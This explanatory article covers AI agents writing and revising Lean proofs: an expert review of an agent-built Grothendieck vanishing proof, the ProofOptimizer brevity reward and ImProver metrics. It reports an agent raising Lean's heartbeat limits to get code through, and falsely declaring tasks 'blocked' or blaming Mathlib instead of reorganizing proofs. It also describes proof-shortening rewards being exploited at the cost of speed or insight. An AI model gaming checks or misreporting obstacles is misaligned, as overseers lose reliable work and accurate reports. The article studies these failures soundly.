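Experts have also begun to explain the proof in person. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about it. Many people will be willing to explain the proof of the most famous problem in number theory. But most of OpenAI's 722 papers are about less famous questions, and for many of them a model's rewrite may be the only readable version anyone makes.

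## An expert's review of a verified proof of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem

Nobody can review 13 million lines of Lean definition by definition, so a smaller proof is a better test of whether machine-written mathematics is fit to build on. In April 2026 Brian Nugent of the University of Utah, an expert on Lean and Mathlib, reviewed a machine-written proof of about 5,000 lines as if it were library code. AI agents revised it in response, and he reviewed it again. Ilin and Nugent (2026) describe the results in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* and argue that agents can now often fill the gaps in a Lean proof, the `sorry`s of the title, but are still bad at deciding which definitions the proof should introduce.

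### The theorem and the first proof

The theorem belongs to algebraic geometry. A sheaf of abelian groups assigns to every open region of a space data that can be added, such as the functions on that region. Data that agree wherever regions overlap combine into data on the union of those regions. A sheaf has cohomology groups, numbered from 0. Group 0 contains the data that exist on the whole space, and the higher groups measure obstructions to building such data from local pieces. The dimension of the space is the number of steps in its longest chain of nested irreducible closed sets, so a point inside a curve inside a surface gives dimension 2.

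Grothendieck proved that on a Noetherian space, all cohomology groups numbered above the space's dimension are zero. On a curve, for instance, only groups 0 and 1 can be nonzero. A space is Noetherian if every shrinking sequence of closed sets stops shrinking after finitely many steps.

The two authors wrote the Lean statement by hand, using only definitions already in Mathlib, so the agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, could not make the theorem trivial with its own definitions. They gave the agent the proof from Robin Hartshorne's textbook *Algebraic Geometry* and told it to follow that proof. A second system, Aristotle, proved some of the smaller lemmas. Work began on March 27, and by April 4 the agent had a complete proof with no `sorry`. *Clawristotle* (2026), the project's public page, puts the cost of the whole project, including later revisions, at about $15,000 at API prices, though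 the authors paid for a $200 subscription.

Hartshorne's argument takes a few pages but relies on a good deal of theory that Mathlib lacked. The agent therefore had to define new objects and prove basic facts about them, which a competition problem rarely requires.

One episode during those nine days foreshadowed the review's findings. Lean measures computational effort in heartbeats and by default gives up on a proof after 200,000 of them. From March 28 the agent's proofs about cohomology kept hitting the limits, so it raised them, at one point to 12.8 million. The project still did not compile reliably. The episode ended on April 1, after one author had told the agent to keep optimizing until everything compiled at the default setting. Removing the higher limits pushed the number of gaps from 3 back up to 24. The agent closed them by splitting its large proofs into named lemmas and storing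 results that Lean had been recomputing each time.

Mathlib's reviewers would have objected to the higher limits at once. According to Mathlib's statement of values, when code changes this setting, "usually something is wrong". The agent also tended to declare a task "blocked" or to blame a gap in Mathlib, until Ilin and Nugent forbade both in their prompts. Raising a limit and giving up are both easier than reorganizing a proof, and the agent reorganized only when somebody had ruled out those easier options.

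### What the two reviews found

Nugent spent a week on the first review and commented on each file and on the project as a whole. The authors turned his review into a checklist, and Claude and OpenAI's Codex worked on it for about two weeks. One automated loop went through the checklist, a second shortened the code, and a final pass tidied names and comments. The paper calls the version before this work state A and the version after it state B.

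| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Confusing names, no clear organization | Fixed |
| Theorem statements | Mostly too narrow to reuse | The agents made every change he had requested but found almost none themselves |
| Interface | Proofs kept unfolding definitions | Later files cleaner, but the interface itself bloated |
| Proof style | Long runs of intermediate claims | Better, though some files remained hard to read |
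| Definitions | Dozens, many of them unnecessary | No noticeable improvement |

State A's proof had the structure an expert would expect. Ilin and Nugent call it remarkable that an agent could produce the proof from a statement and a textbook argument, which they say was impossible a year earlier. Nugent's complaints are about what someone else could do with the 5,000 lines.

The agents usually proved only what their next step required. When they set out to show that x = y, they sometimes noticed that the rest of the argument needed only "if x = 0, then y = 0", and proved that weaker fact instead. Several theorems about short exact sequences (three objects linked so that the middle one is built from the other two) assumed that the sequence came from one particular construction, although they hold for every short exact sequence. When Nugent pointed out these cases, the agents fixed them all,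 even when that meant reworking a lot of code. When he asked them to find similar cases on their own, they made only a few artificial changes.

A definition's interface (programmers call it an API) is the set of lemmas through which other proofs use the definition without looking inside it. Mathlib had a definition of sheaf cohomology but no interface for it, so in state A the agent unfolded the definition every time. Nugent asked for an interface, and the file the agents created for it made the later proofs much cleaner. But the agents added a lemma whenever one of those proofs needed another fact, and the file grew to almost 800 lines. A person would have looked for a few general properties from which the rest follow. The agents did better with dimension, a much simpler notion, and their interface for it came close to Mathlib's standard.

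### Why a bad definition costs more than an ugly proof

The agent introduced 62 definitions, and Nugent considered only one of them properly done. That definition describes the inclusion of a closed set into the space around it. Mathlib already had the same construction for open sets, and the agent probably copied it and its accompanying lemmas.

In a Lean project, a bad definition does more damage than a bad proof. Once Lean has accepted a theorem, later proofs depend only on its statement, so an ugly proof mostly troubles the people who maintain it. But definitions appear in theorem statements, so everyone who uses those theorems has to deal with a bad one.

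Even a harmless-looking definition can get in the way. State A had one that meant roughly "n is less than the dimension of X", which is no shorter to use than the inequality. Many tactics decide what to do from the form of the goal, and a new name hides that form. A toy version shows the effect, with `omega`, a tactic that proves inequalities between whole numbers:

```
def IsSmall (n : ℕ) : Prop := n < 10

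example (n : ℕ) (h : n < 5) : n < 10 := by omega      -- succeeds
example (n : ℕ) (h : n < 5) : IsSmall n := by omega   -- fails
```

The two claims are the same, but `omega` doesn't replace the name `IsSmall` with its definition. Lean has another keyword, `abbrev`, for names that tactics may replace with their definitions. When the agent gave Mathlib's notion of height a second name for closed sets, it used `def` where it should have used `abbrev`. Mathlib's theorems about height then no longer applied directly, and the agent had to unfold its own definition each time it used one.

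Duplicate definitions cause stranger problems. The agent defined `sheafH_filtered_colimit_h1_sectionsFunctor`, which is equivalent to Mathlib's `sheafSections` and, despite its name, has nothing to do with filtered colimits or the first cohomology group. Suppose a later author registers a property for the copy, such as that it respects addition. If someone else then proves that the copy equals the original and replaces one with the other, Lean may reject the result because their registered properties don't match exactly. Ilin and Nugent count such errors among the most confusing in Lean.

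The most serious mistakes concern generality. The agent defined finitely generated subsheaves only for sheaves of abelian groups on a topological space, which was all the theorem needed, but the idea applies much more widely, for instance to sheaves of rings. Anyone who needs the general version later must define it, show how it relates to the agent's version and transfer every useful theorem. Ilin and Nugent say this can be harder than starting again.

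Ugly proofs cause problems too. Long ones can be slow to check, and Ilin and Nugent warn that proofs relying on two expressions unfolding to the same thing are likely to break when the library changes. But an agent can replace a bad proof without changing the theorems that depend on it, while replacing a bad definition may mean rewriting every theorem that uses it.

### Requests with a checkable target

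Most of the successful revisions had a clear test for completion, such as whether an old name no longer appeared anywhere, a file had a new title, or a theorem had lost an unnecessary assumption. A good definition has no such test, because its value depends on proofs that nobody has written yet. When Nugent asked for a usable interface, the agents could address every specific complaint and still produce a poor one.

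The loop that shortened the code had the clearest target, the number of lines, and could keep only changes that compiled. It removed real redundancy, but line count is only a proxy metric, whether it guides an agent's revisions, as here, or is used as a training reward. Ilin and Nugent found line count only loosely related to what the review had asked for. They suggest that experts spend their limited time on definitions, statements and overall organization, and leave narrow changes with a clear finishing point to agents.

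The study covers one theorem and one reviewer, who was also an author and knew which version he was reading. The code, both reviews and the logs are public, so other experts can check whether they agree with him. The study also has no human comparison. A newcomer's first large Lean project might contain many poor definitions too, so 1 in 62 shows how far the code was from Mathlib's standard but not how it compares with a beginner's.

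The models also date from spring 2026. In November, a later version of Claude helped Luke Sernau's team rebuild the proof of the Riemann hypothesis at a fraction of its length, which required changes across the whole project. Agents therefore probably no longer struggle with every kind of large-scale reorganization. The rebuild is weaker evidence about definitions, because people directed the work and aimed for a shorter or more readable proof, not a library for others to extend.

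### What Mathlib's reviewers look for

Nugent's priorities are close to Mathlib's. Its maintainers promise to keep accepted code working indefinitely and have the slogan "zero sorrys is a starting point, not an end point". In their statement of values, they say they give definitions the most attention in review, followed by theorems, which should assume as little and conclude as much as is reasonable. New definitions should come with an interface. Readable proofs are desirable but matter less. The maintainers want each definition to serve as many users as possible, so Mathlib's calculus also works over the p-adic numbers, and its manifolds may have infinitely many dimensions.

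Mathlib's *Pull Request Review Guide* orders a reviewer's questions about a pull request (a proposed change to the code) roughly from easiest to hardest. Style and documentation come first, followed by where the code belongs and how it could be improved, and finally how well the contribution fits the library. The guide suggests that reviewers need several months of experience before they can answer the last group. The agents in the Grothendieck project did well on the early items and badly on the late ones, so they struggled with much the same things as new human reviewers.

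One of the hardest questions is whether a result is general enough for future needs. The guide suggests asking instead whether the literature contains a more general version that uses only concepts already in Mathlib, which is easier to answer. A model could plausibly search for such a version. The search would not catch every narrow definition, but it would replace part of the judgment about future reuse with a task that has a clear end.

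PreCFSG's *Quality, Elegance, Discipline*, a set of guidelines for AI-written proofs, lists similar faults as symptoms of machine authorship. One is the "wall of `have`s", a long run of intermediate claims, each introduced by the tactic `have`, before the reader can see what they are for. People more often start from the goal and reduce it to simpler goals. Other symptoms are several tactics nested in one line, single proofs of hundreds or even thousands of lines, and separate definitions for trivial concepts. *Quality, Elegance, Discipline* also notes that people normally return to a finished result to generalize it, and describes this as one of the most important kinds of progress.

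Nugent found several of the same faults, so they are less likely to reflect one reviewer's taste. But the faults are not universal, since the theorems and lemmas in the Fermat proof are mostly short.

The PreCFSG guidelines favor targeting faults that a program can measure. They propose penalizing long proofs so that models split them into lemmas, but add a question mark to the idea that those lemmas would be useful. The Grothendieck project gives a reason for that doubt, since its agents readily produced lemmas that served only one proof. A penalty on the number of definitions has a similar weakness, because it would count equally against `familyMap`, which saves one character of typing, and the one definition that Nugent wanted to keep.

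### Whether models can judge a contribution

If models could do what Mathlib's reviewers do, their verdicts could help train other models and reduce the reviewers' workload. In *MathlibPR*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) cite a backlog of about 300 pull requests and a median wait of around two weeks. They collected 15,895 versions of past contributions, all of which compile. Mathlib had accepted 11,409 of them, and the other 4,486 were later revised or never accepted. A model had to classify each version as accepted or not, using the code, Mathlib's guidelines and, in the fullest setting, automatic diagnostics and the author's description. It did not see the reviewers' comments.

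Codex, running GPT-5.4, could also search the rest of the library. On a sample of 1,000 versions, half of which Mathlib had accepted, it approved 92 percent of the accepted versions but rejected only 12 percent of the others. Its average accuracy over the two groups was 52 percent, compared with 50 percent for a reviewer who approved everything. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no usable answer in 44 percent of cases, often because it exceeded a five-minute limit, so its low accuracy is weak evidence about its judgment. The agents also gave each version a numerical score, which was somewhat informative. Codex scored a random accepted version above a random unaccepted one about 61 percent of the time, and Claude Code did so 66 percent of the time among its usable answers.

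These results probably underestimate what even the models of that spring could do. Xie and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning setting at "none", although reasoning seems likely to help in judging a design. They also don't know how well human experts would score on the same evidence. When they examined 30 contributions that were never accepted, they found a documented technical objection in only 20. But removing all such contributions from the test changed the results by less than one percentage point, so they don't explain the poor scores.

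The agents' reasons resemble the Grothendieck findings. In the 41 cases where Codex declined to decide, it raised concerns about documentation about three quarters of the time, but never about how well the code fitted Mathlib's existing interfaces. Xie and colleagues compared 12 correct rejections with what reviewers had written. Codex had identified the actual problem in two of its three cases and part of it in the third. In six rejections, two smaller models gave reasons that were unrelated to the reviewers' objections or unsupported by them.

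The reasons matter because Xie and colleagues suggest using this history for training. For 3,687 accepted contributions, they have both an earlier version that compiled and the final one, which form a natural preference pair. These pairs reflect real decisions by experts, and nobody has to define good design first. But a pair doesn't show why the final version was preferred. If many revisions fix names or comments, a model could learn to reward good names and comments but fail to penalize bad definitions.

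Mathlib's current policy leaves the judgment with people. Its contribution guide does not ban AI, but contributors must disclose which tools they used and how, understand everything an AI wrote, and vouch for all the code. According to the guide, AI-written code misses the library's standards "by a large margin" as of March 2026. Better models could make that assessment out of date, but Mathlib would still have a reason for caution because it also uses review to teach newcomers. Reviewers are short of time, and many will not review code unless a human wrote it.

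Models may be more welcome as assistants. In a February 2026 discussion, Joseph Myers proposed that AI handle the more mechanical parts of review. Morrison (2026), in *botbaki*, replied that a tool for this already existed. Using AI this way fits the division of labor that Ilin and Nugent recommend, in which people remain responsible for the definitions.

### A library for machines to search

All these standards are meant for code that people will use. In February, Buzzard (2026) asked in *sloplib* what would be wrong with letting AI write a separate library of poor but correct Lean. His Fermat project needed many facts about elliptic curves, and he thought current tools could prove them, though the proofs might be ten times as long as necessary. Later that month, Paris (2026), in *Potentially useful results from an AI-assisted formalization*, offered the Mathlib community results from about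 28,800 lines of agent-written Lean, without claiming that they met its standards.

Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin have proposed a repository for such material called "merely-true". *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, a blog post by thequantummilkman, quotes their plan in full. The repository would accept any Lean code from approved accounts that compiles without `sorry` or new axioms, and no person would review it. At each new release of Lean, the maintainers would delete every file that no longer compiled and hope that agents would repair and restore it. The blogger would rather keep the broken theorems and mark their proofs with `sorry`, since deletion could regularly remove large parts of the library.

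Ilin and Nugent accept part of this reply. They agree that an agent can search thousands of narrow lemmas for a useful one, and that code like theirs could be valuable in such a repository, though not in Mathlib. The Fermat proof supports this view, because its agents found and used one another's theorems through descriptions in ordinary language. But bad definitions still cause some problems for agents. Lean's tactics fail on a disguised inequality whether a person or an agent calls them, and an agent that finds two incompatible versions of one concept still has to connect them or prove the result again, though it may simply do that if computing is cheap enough.

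People still have to know what the theorems in such a repository mean, so they must trust the definitions in the statements. The statement of Ilin and Nugent's main theorem uses only Mathlib's definitions, so a geometer can cite it without ever seeing the agent's 62. But anyone who wants to use an intermediate lemma about the agent's finitely generated subsheaves has to read the agent's definition first, even if a machine found the lemma for them. In October 2026, a group of 32 mathematicians who met at Harvard recommended that subject experts guide the construction and upkeep of reusable formal libraries (Harvard CMSA, *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI*, 2026). A repository without review could exist alongside such libraries, and it would be easiest to trust where its theorems, like Ilin and Nugent's main theorem, use definitions that experts have already checked.

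## ProofOptimizer and the reward for shorter proofs

The agents in the Grothendieck project cut lines because people had instructed them to through a loop. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to take a Lean proof and return a shorter proof of the same statement. Brevity is about the simplest style preference anyone could train, because a program can count a proof's length as reliably as Lean can check the proof, and nobody has to judge which of two proofs is better.

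### Why provers write long proofs

ByteDance's Seed-Prover entered the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, but finished its proof of Problem 1, a combinatorics question, only after the contest. ByteDance Seed (2025), the team that built the system, reports that this took four more days of search. The proof has 4,357 lines and, according to Gu and colleagues, is 16 times as long, in characters, as its counterpart in ordinary mathematical prose.

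*Seed-Prover* (Chen et al., 2025) describes a reward of 1 if the model proves the statement and 0 if it doesn't, with a penalty if the model fails to write lemmas before the main theorem. Neither the reward nor the penalty depends on length, so a 4,000-line proof earns as much as a 400-line one.

Proofs probably grow longer because extra steps raise the chance of success. Suppose each of three tactics has a 50 percent chance of finishing a step, independently of the others. Including all three, each behind Lean's `try` keyword, which ignores a failure, raises the chance to 87.5 percent. A model trained only on whether its proofs are accepted should therefore come to produce the longer version. Goedel-Prover-V2, an open prover whose proofs Gu and colleagues used, shows this pattern. In its proof of a problem from the 1993 Putnam, an undergraduate contest, one step contains seven `try` commands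 in a row.

Seed-Prover's search method probably makes its proofs longer. On the hardest problems, including Problem 1, it collects thousands of proved facts about the problem, removes those that are irrelevant or have short proofs, and keeps a few hundred of the rest. Chen and colleagues found that facts the model rarely manages to prove are often crucial, so the filter makes sense, but it also means the final proof draws on long arguments.

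Other provers write long proofs. In Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, the proofs of the first three problems from the December 2025 contest are 652, 556 and 1,333 lines long.

### What counts as short

Let p be the proof that the model receives and q a new proof of the same statement x in the same context c. Gu and colleagues want the shortest proof that Lean accepts:

minimize |q| subject to v(c, x, q) = 1,

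where |q| is the number of tokens in q. A token here is roughly a word, a number or a symbol of Lean code. One of their examples asks for a proof that abc = −56, given 3a + b + c = −3, a + 3b + c = 9 and a + b + 3c = 19. The model's final version has 11 tokens, nine of them in the first line:

```
have : a = -4 := by linarith
subst_vars
nlinarith
```

The token count leaves out the statement, comments and line breaks, and a long name counts the same as a short one. So the model gains nothing by renaming a variable from `total` to `t` or deleting a helpful comment. But `linarith`, which searches for a proof by linear arithmetic, also counts as one token, however much work it does. Replacing ten written steps with one such call therefore looks like a large simplification.

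### Training without human examples

A model could learn to shorten proofs by training on pairs of long and short versions, but hardly any such pairs existed for long machine-written proofs, so Gu and colleagues had to create both the long and short versions.

ProofOptimizer starts from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general language model, and trains it on about a billion tokens of Lean and related mathematics. The researchers also needed theorems to prove, but they estimated that only about 5 percent of the problems in the large collection they used asked for a proof rather than a calculation. So they trained a model to turn written solutions into sketches, which are Lean proofs of usually two to ten steps with `sorry` in place of the details. In a problem about an arithmetic progression, for example, one step might claim that the nth term is 2n − 1. Each such step became a separate theorem,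 which gave 518,000 in total. A script removed the trivial ones by trying Lean's standard automatic tactics, which left 307,000. Goedel-Prover-V2 attempted each of these four times and proved 145,000 of them. Its proofs, with a median length of 204 tokens, became the material to shorten.

The first training method was expert iteration, in which a model learns from the best of its own outputs. Each round has three steps:

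1. The model writes four shorter versions of every proof.
2. Lean discards those that fail, and the shortest survivor becomes the current proof. If none is shorter, the old proof stays.
3. The model trains on the pairs in which the new proof is at least 20 percent shorter than the old one.

Suppose a 400-token proof has four shortened versions of 380, 330, 310 and 250 tokens, and the 250-token version fails. The shortest valid version has 310 tokens, and since that is below the limit of 320, the pair (400, 310) enters the training data. In the next round the shortest valid version has 270 tokens, which is only 13 percent shorter than 310 and so too small a cut to learn from. But Gu and colleagues also pair each new proof with the original, so the model trains on (400, 270), a larger cut than it has yet made in one step.

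The 20 percent rule keeps the model from learning trivial edits. But the procedure doesn't check how a proof became shorter, so any bad practice that saves tokens enters the next round's training data.

### A reward for relative shortening

The second method, reinforcement learning, gives the model a numerical score for each attempt. The reward is

R = (|p| − |q|) / |p|

if Lean accepts q and q is no longer than p, and 0 otherwise. Halving a proof earns 0.5 whether it had 100 tokens or 1,000. The rule is a correctness gate, so a wrong proof earns nothing however short it is.

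The October 2025 preprint (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the numerator with its terms reversed, as |q| − |p|. With that sign, every successful shortening would earn a negative reward, and the model would score higher by failing to shorten a proof. This must be a misprint, because the trained model does shorten proofs and the version published in 2026 has the correct sign.

Training uses a variant of GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at the same task. The model writes eight versions of a proof, and each version's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the eight. Here is one invented update for a proof of 200 tokens:

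| Version | Tokens | Accepted by Lean | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | yes | 0.5 | +0.375 |
| 2 | 140 | yes | 0.3 | +0.175 |
| 3 | 160 | yes | 0.2 | +0.075 |
| 4 | 200 | yes | 0 | −0.125 |
| 5 | 240 | yes | 0 | −0.125 |
| 6, 7, 8 | 20, 60, 90 | no | 0 | −0.125 each |

The rewards add up to 1, so the average is 0.125. The update makes the first three versions more likely, especially the first, and the other five less likely. Version 6 would have cut 90 percent of the proof, but it is scored the same as leaving the proof unchanged. The misprinted sign would reverse the sign of every advantage in the table, and the model would learn to write failed or padded proofs.

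This reward encourages the model to do well on average in a single attempt, rather than to find the shortest proof in many attempts. Suppose a cautious edit always shortens a proof by 20 percent, and a bold one shortens it by 60 percent but works only a quarter of the time. The bold edit earns 0.15 on average and the cautious one earns 0.20, so training favors the cautious edit. But someone who can run the model 32 times and keep the shortest proof should prefer the bold edit, which would almost certainly work at least once.

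### How much shorter the proofs became

Gu and colleagues tested their models on 194 proofs of problems from miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems, and 75 from PutnamBench, all written by Goedel-Prover-V2. They first ran a linter, a program that deletes tactics with no effect on the proof state. It shortened the average proof by 9 percent on miniF2F and 7 percent on PutnamBench. As with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, deleting unused code removed only a small part of the excess.

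The table shows the average further cut, in percent, from one attempt and from the best of 32.

| Model | miniF2F, one attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, one attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.3 | 57.2 | 5.5 | 18.0 |
| Base model | 17.6 | 56.2 | 3.9 | 20.5 |
| Two rounds of expert iteration | 45.1 | 70.6 | 6.9 | 24.7 |
| Three rounds of expert iteration | 49.0 | 72.3 | 8.2 | 26.3 |
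| Two rounds, then reinforcement learning | 63.6 | 70.9 | 14.9 | 21.1 |

Reinforcement learning greatly improved single attempts. On PutnamBench, however, the reduction from the best of 32 attempts fell from 24.7 to 21.1 percent because the attempts had become too similar. Gu and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on the test proofs themselves, starting with the model from two rounds of expert iteration. Training on the test proofs is legitimate here because Lean checks every result. In single attempts, this model shortened proofs by 72.5 and 23.8 percent, and its best of 32 was less than one point better.

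For the largest cuts, Gu and colleagues went back to the model from three rounds of expert iteration, whose outputs were more varied. In each round of shortening, the model wrote 64 versions of a proof, and they kept the shortest valid one as the starting point for the next round. After six such rounds and two more with 1,024 versions each, the average cut in proof length reached 87.9 percent on miniF2F and 57.2 percent on PutnamBench.

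These figures average the percentage for each proof, so a short proof counts as much as a long one. Total code length fell by 78 percent on miniF2F, where the mean proof went from 334 tokens to 75, and by 45 percent on PutnamBench, where it went from 1,468 to 811. The long proofs, which most need shortening, shrank by the smallest percentage. Gu and colleagues explain that a long proof has more to cut but is harder for the model to shorten correctly.

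The ProofOptimizer paper also tested repairing failed attempts by giving them, with Lean's error messages, to Goedel-Prover-V2, a prover trained for correctness. It repaired 62 percent of them on miniF2F, but the repairs added length back. Even after the linter had removed useless steps, fewer than 5 percent of the repaired proofs were shorter than the best one ProofOptimizer had already found, and many were longer than the original.

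Seed-Prover's IMO proofs were a harder test. Gu and colleagues spent about 3,000 hours of computing on H100 chips per problem.

| Problem | Tokens before | Tokens after | Cut | Speedup in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,478 | 20,506 | 43.8% | 1.02× |
| 3 | 16,377 | 7,907 | 51.7% | 1.02× |
| 4 | 29,147 | 14,531 | 50.1% | 1.25× |
| 5 | 8,658 | 4,002 | 53.8% | 1.81× |

The proofs were too long for the model to handle whole, so it shortened each lemma separately and left the statements unchanged. The proof of Problem 1 still has the same 80 theorems and lemmas, including any that a better plan would avoid. This probably limits how much the method can shorten a proof, because the much larger cut in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came partly from simplifications across file boundaries. The method also cannot improve a badly chosen statement or definition, which Ilin and Nugent considered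 more harmful than an ugly proof.

Shorter proofs may also be better training data for other models. Gu and colleagues trained two copies of their base model on proofs of the same problems, one on the originals (147 tokens on average) and one on shortened versions (85 tokens). The copy trained on the shortened proofs did about 2 percent better on miniF2F. The gain is small, and they call the experiment preliminary, but it gives developers a reason to shorten even proofs that nobody will read.

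### A short proof that takes 15 times as long

Repeated shortening also made most of the proofs run more than 10 percent faster (114 of 194 on miniF2F and 50 of 75 on PutnamBench). In one extreme case, a single call to the tactic `omega` replaced a proof that checked every integer from −448 to −1, and it ran five times as fast.

Sometimes the opposite happens. One miniF2F problem is to show that if two positive whole numbers m and n have greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112, then m + n is at least 72.

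Both Lean proofs start from mn = 8 × 112 = 896 and derive a contradiction from the assumption that m + n is less than 72, which means m and n are both at most 71. The original proof tries each value of m. For each one, the equation mn = 896 leaves at most one possible n, which `omega` can usually rule out. If m = 10, for instance, n would have to be 89.6. This eliminates 69 of the 71 values. The proof goes through the values of n only for the remaining two, m = 28 and m = 32, which pair with each other. These cases fail too, because the greatest common divisor of 28 and 32 is 4, not 8.

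ProofOptimizer removed the call to `omega`. Its version ends with this line:

```
interval_cases m <;> interval_cases n <;> simp_all
```

The shorter proof tries every n for every m, which makes 71 × 71 = 5,041 cases. The original needed about 213: 71 values of m, then 71 values of n for each of the two that survived. The time rose from 4.9 seconds to 74.6. The reward didn't include time, so the model saved a few tokens even though the proof took over a minute longer.

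It is less clear which version is easier to read. The short one is easy to follow because it checks every case, but neither explains why 72 is the answer. A person would write m = 8a and n = 8b, where a and b have no common factor and ab = 14. These must be 1 and 14 or 2 and 7, so a + b is at least 9 and m + n is at least 72. That argument needs several explicit steps in Lean, so a reward for brevity would favor the exhaustive search.

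In a second example, shortening the proof removed an explanation that the original did contain. In a problem from the 1984 AIME, an American school contest, each term of a sequence is one more than the last, the first 98 terms add up to 137, and the solver must add up every second term. The original proof derives a formula for the terms and uses it to find the first one. The shortened proof writes out both sums in full and solves the result with `linarith`. It has two tactics and takes 10.8 seconds instead of 0.9.

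### Heartbeats in place of length

Gu and colleagues then repeated the procedure, but kept the proof with the fewest heartbeats, Lean's unit of computational effort, instead of the one with the fewest tokens. They didn't retrain the model, so it still proposed the kinds of edits it had learned in training to shorten proofs.

| | Original | Chosen by length | Chosen by heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|
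| miniF2F, mean tokens | 334 | 75 | 96 |
| miniF2F, proofs over 10% faster | | 114 of 194 | 138 of 194 |
| miniF2F, proofs over 50% faster | | 56 of 194 | 81 of 194 |
| PutnamBench, mean tokens | 1,468 | 811 | 904 |

On miniF2F, the short but slow proofs disappeared, and the average proof was only 21 tokens longer. Since length and heartbeats usually fall together, a designer loses little by tracking both. Gu and colleagues suggest combining the two measures but did not try it. Neither measure shows whether a proof will still work with a new version of the library.

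The fix was easy because the fault was measurable. Lean could count the heartbeats of every candidate, and the model was already producing some fast ones. Insight can't be counted this way, so a proof that consists of one quick call to `omega` scores very well on length and speed whether or not it offers any insight.

### Whether shorter proofs are easier to read

The first reason Gu and colleagues give for shortening proofs is to help people understand them. Their prompt asks the model for a proof that is "shorter and more readable", and Meta FAIR's project page, *ProofOptimizer*, describes the results as "significantly more concise and readable". But the reward included only length and correctness, and they report no test in which a person judged readability, so the evidence for readability is the examples they print.

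In these examples, shortening made one proof less instructive and another clearer. The original proof that abc = −56 takes 214 tokens. It subtracts the equations to get b = a + 6 and c = a + 11, finds a = −4, b = 2 and c = 7, and multiplies. It is cluttered with nested claims under names like `h31`, but a student could learn from it how to solve the system. The 11-token version gives the value of a and omits b and c. A Putnam proof about a sequence built from factorials and powers of 2 became clearer when it shrank from 320 tokens to 34. The short version still shows an induction with three starting cases and one general step. In the original, redundant claims and a long string of simplification commands made the same induction hard to see.

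Part of the difficulty is that the better proof depends on the reader, as with the two intersection proofs, and a single number for length can't reflect that. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a benchmark of proof quality, adds that even mathematicians may disagree about which of two proofs is more elegant.

One alternative is to ask a language model to judge quality directly. Caldwell (2026), in *ProofJudge*, has a model score Lean code on its use of the library, choice of automation, structure, statement and fit with Mathlib's conventions, but not on length. He tested six models on 218 declarations that Mathlib's reviewers had sent back for revision, and checked whether each model scored the accepted version above the first one. The weakest model did so 63.5 percent of the time and the best, Claude Sonnet 5, 80.8 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 had also selected the 218 pairs, which may have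 helped it. Caldwell doesn't report how often a rule that always prefers the shorter version would have agreed with the reviewers, so his results don't show how much better than length the judges are. The rule would have agreed in his main example, where the accepted version replaces a whole proof with one line that cites an existing theorem.

The judges are also inconsistent, whereas a token count is the same every time. When Caldwell reran a judge on the same code, between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts changed. A model trained on such a noisy reward might learn little from it or learn to exploit it.

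Gu and colleagues chose length as a starting point because it is a natural measure of simplicity that a program can compute exactly, and because training on it needs no human labels. They leave room for other measures, since their method accepts any that a program can compute from the proof. Length seems like the right choice for proofs like Seed-Prover's, because even a crude measure will remove seven `try` commands in a row, which benefit nobody.

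The case for shortening proofs weakens as they get shorter. Gu and colleagues observe that many miniF2F proofs shrink to a single step, usually a call to one automatic tactic. Going from 1,000 tokens to 100 probably helps most readers, but going from 30 to one often removes what remains of the argument. The reward doesn't account for this difference and is slightly higher for the second cut, at 0.97 against 0.9.

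Lean users raised related questions when the preprint appeared. Xu (2025), in the chat thread *ProofOptimizer*, welcomed it as "a golfing model", since Lean users call shortening a working proof "golfing". Kim Morrison worried in the same thread that all the proofs it had learned from seemed to come from one prover. Bolton Bailey asked whether it could shorten the human-written proofs in Mathlib and keep them readable. Gu and colleagues tested only machine-written proofs. Mathlib's proofs contain much less padding, so a model would sooner have to cut parts of the argument itself.

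## ImProver 2 and the training of several structural preferences

Ahuja and colleagues trained and tested ImProver 2 on human-written proofs from Mathlib and several research projects. They trained a separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter model for each of three preferences: proofs with few steps, proofs that name few library lemmas, and proofs divided into many independent parts. As with ProofOptimizer, Lean checks every rewrite and a program scores it. A program can count lemma names and subproofs as easily as tokens, but these counts are less obviously measures of a proof's quality.

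### The original ImProver and its readability score

The first ImProver was an agent that prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite proofs, without any further training. *ImProver* (Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues, 2024) scored a proof's readability as the share of its tactics that are `have` steps with a written-out claim, because textbook proofs also state their intermediate claims.

This score is easy to inflate. The explicit proof that s ∩ t = t ∩ s has eight tactics and no `have`, so it scores 0. Adding eight unused copies of `have : 1 = 1 := rfl` raises the score to 8/16, or 0.5. The conference version of *ImProver* (Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues, 2025) renamed the metric "declarative" and warned that a model could raise it with unused `have` steps. It tried to prevent this by showing GPT-4o human-written examples of good rewrites. Examples may be enough when a model only follows a prompt, but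 ImProver 2 learns from the score, so its metrics needed better protection.

### Counting tactics and lemma names

ImProver 2's length metric is the negative of the number of tactics in a proof, and its dependency metric counts the different library theorems that the proof names. The idea for the dependency metric came from Heather Macbeth, a mathematician at Imperial College London, and the aim is to spare people from remembering large numbers of lemma names.

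One of the test theorems comes from a formalization in set theory. It states that a belongs to the product of x and y exactly when a is a pair ⟨b, c⟩ with b in x and c in y. The human proof treats the two directions separately and takes the pair apart in each. The model trained for length replaced all of it with one line:

```
simp_all [cross, ...] <;> aesop     -- the dots stand for four named lemmas
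```

The model trained for dependencies wrote this:

```
intro a
constructor <;> intro h <;> simp [cross] at h ⊢ <;> aesop
```

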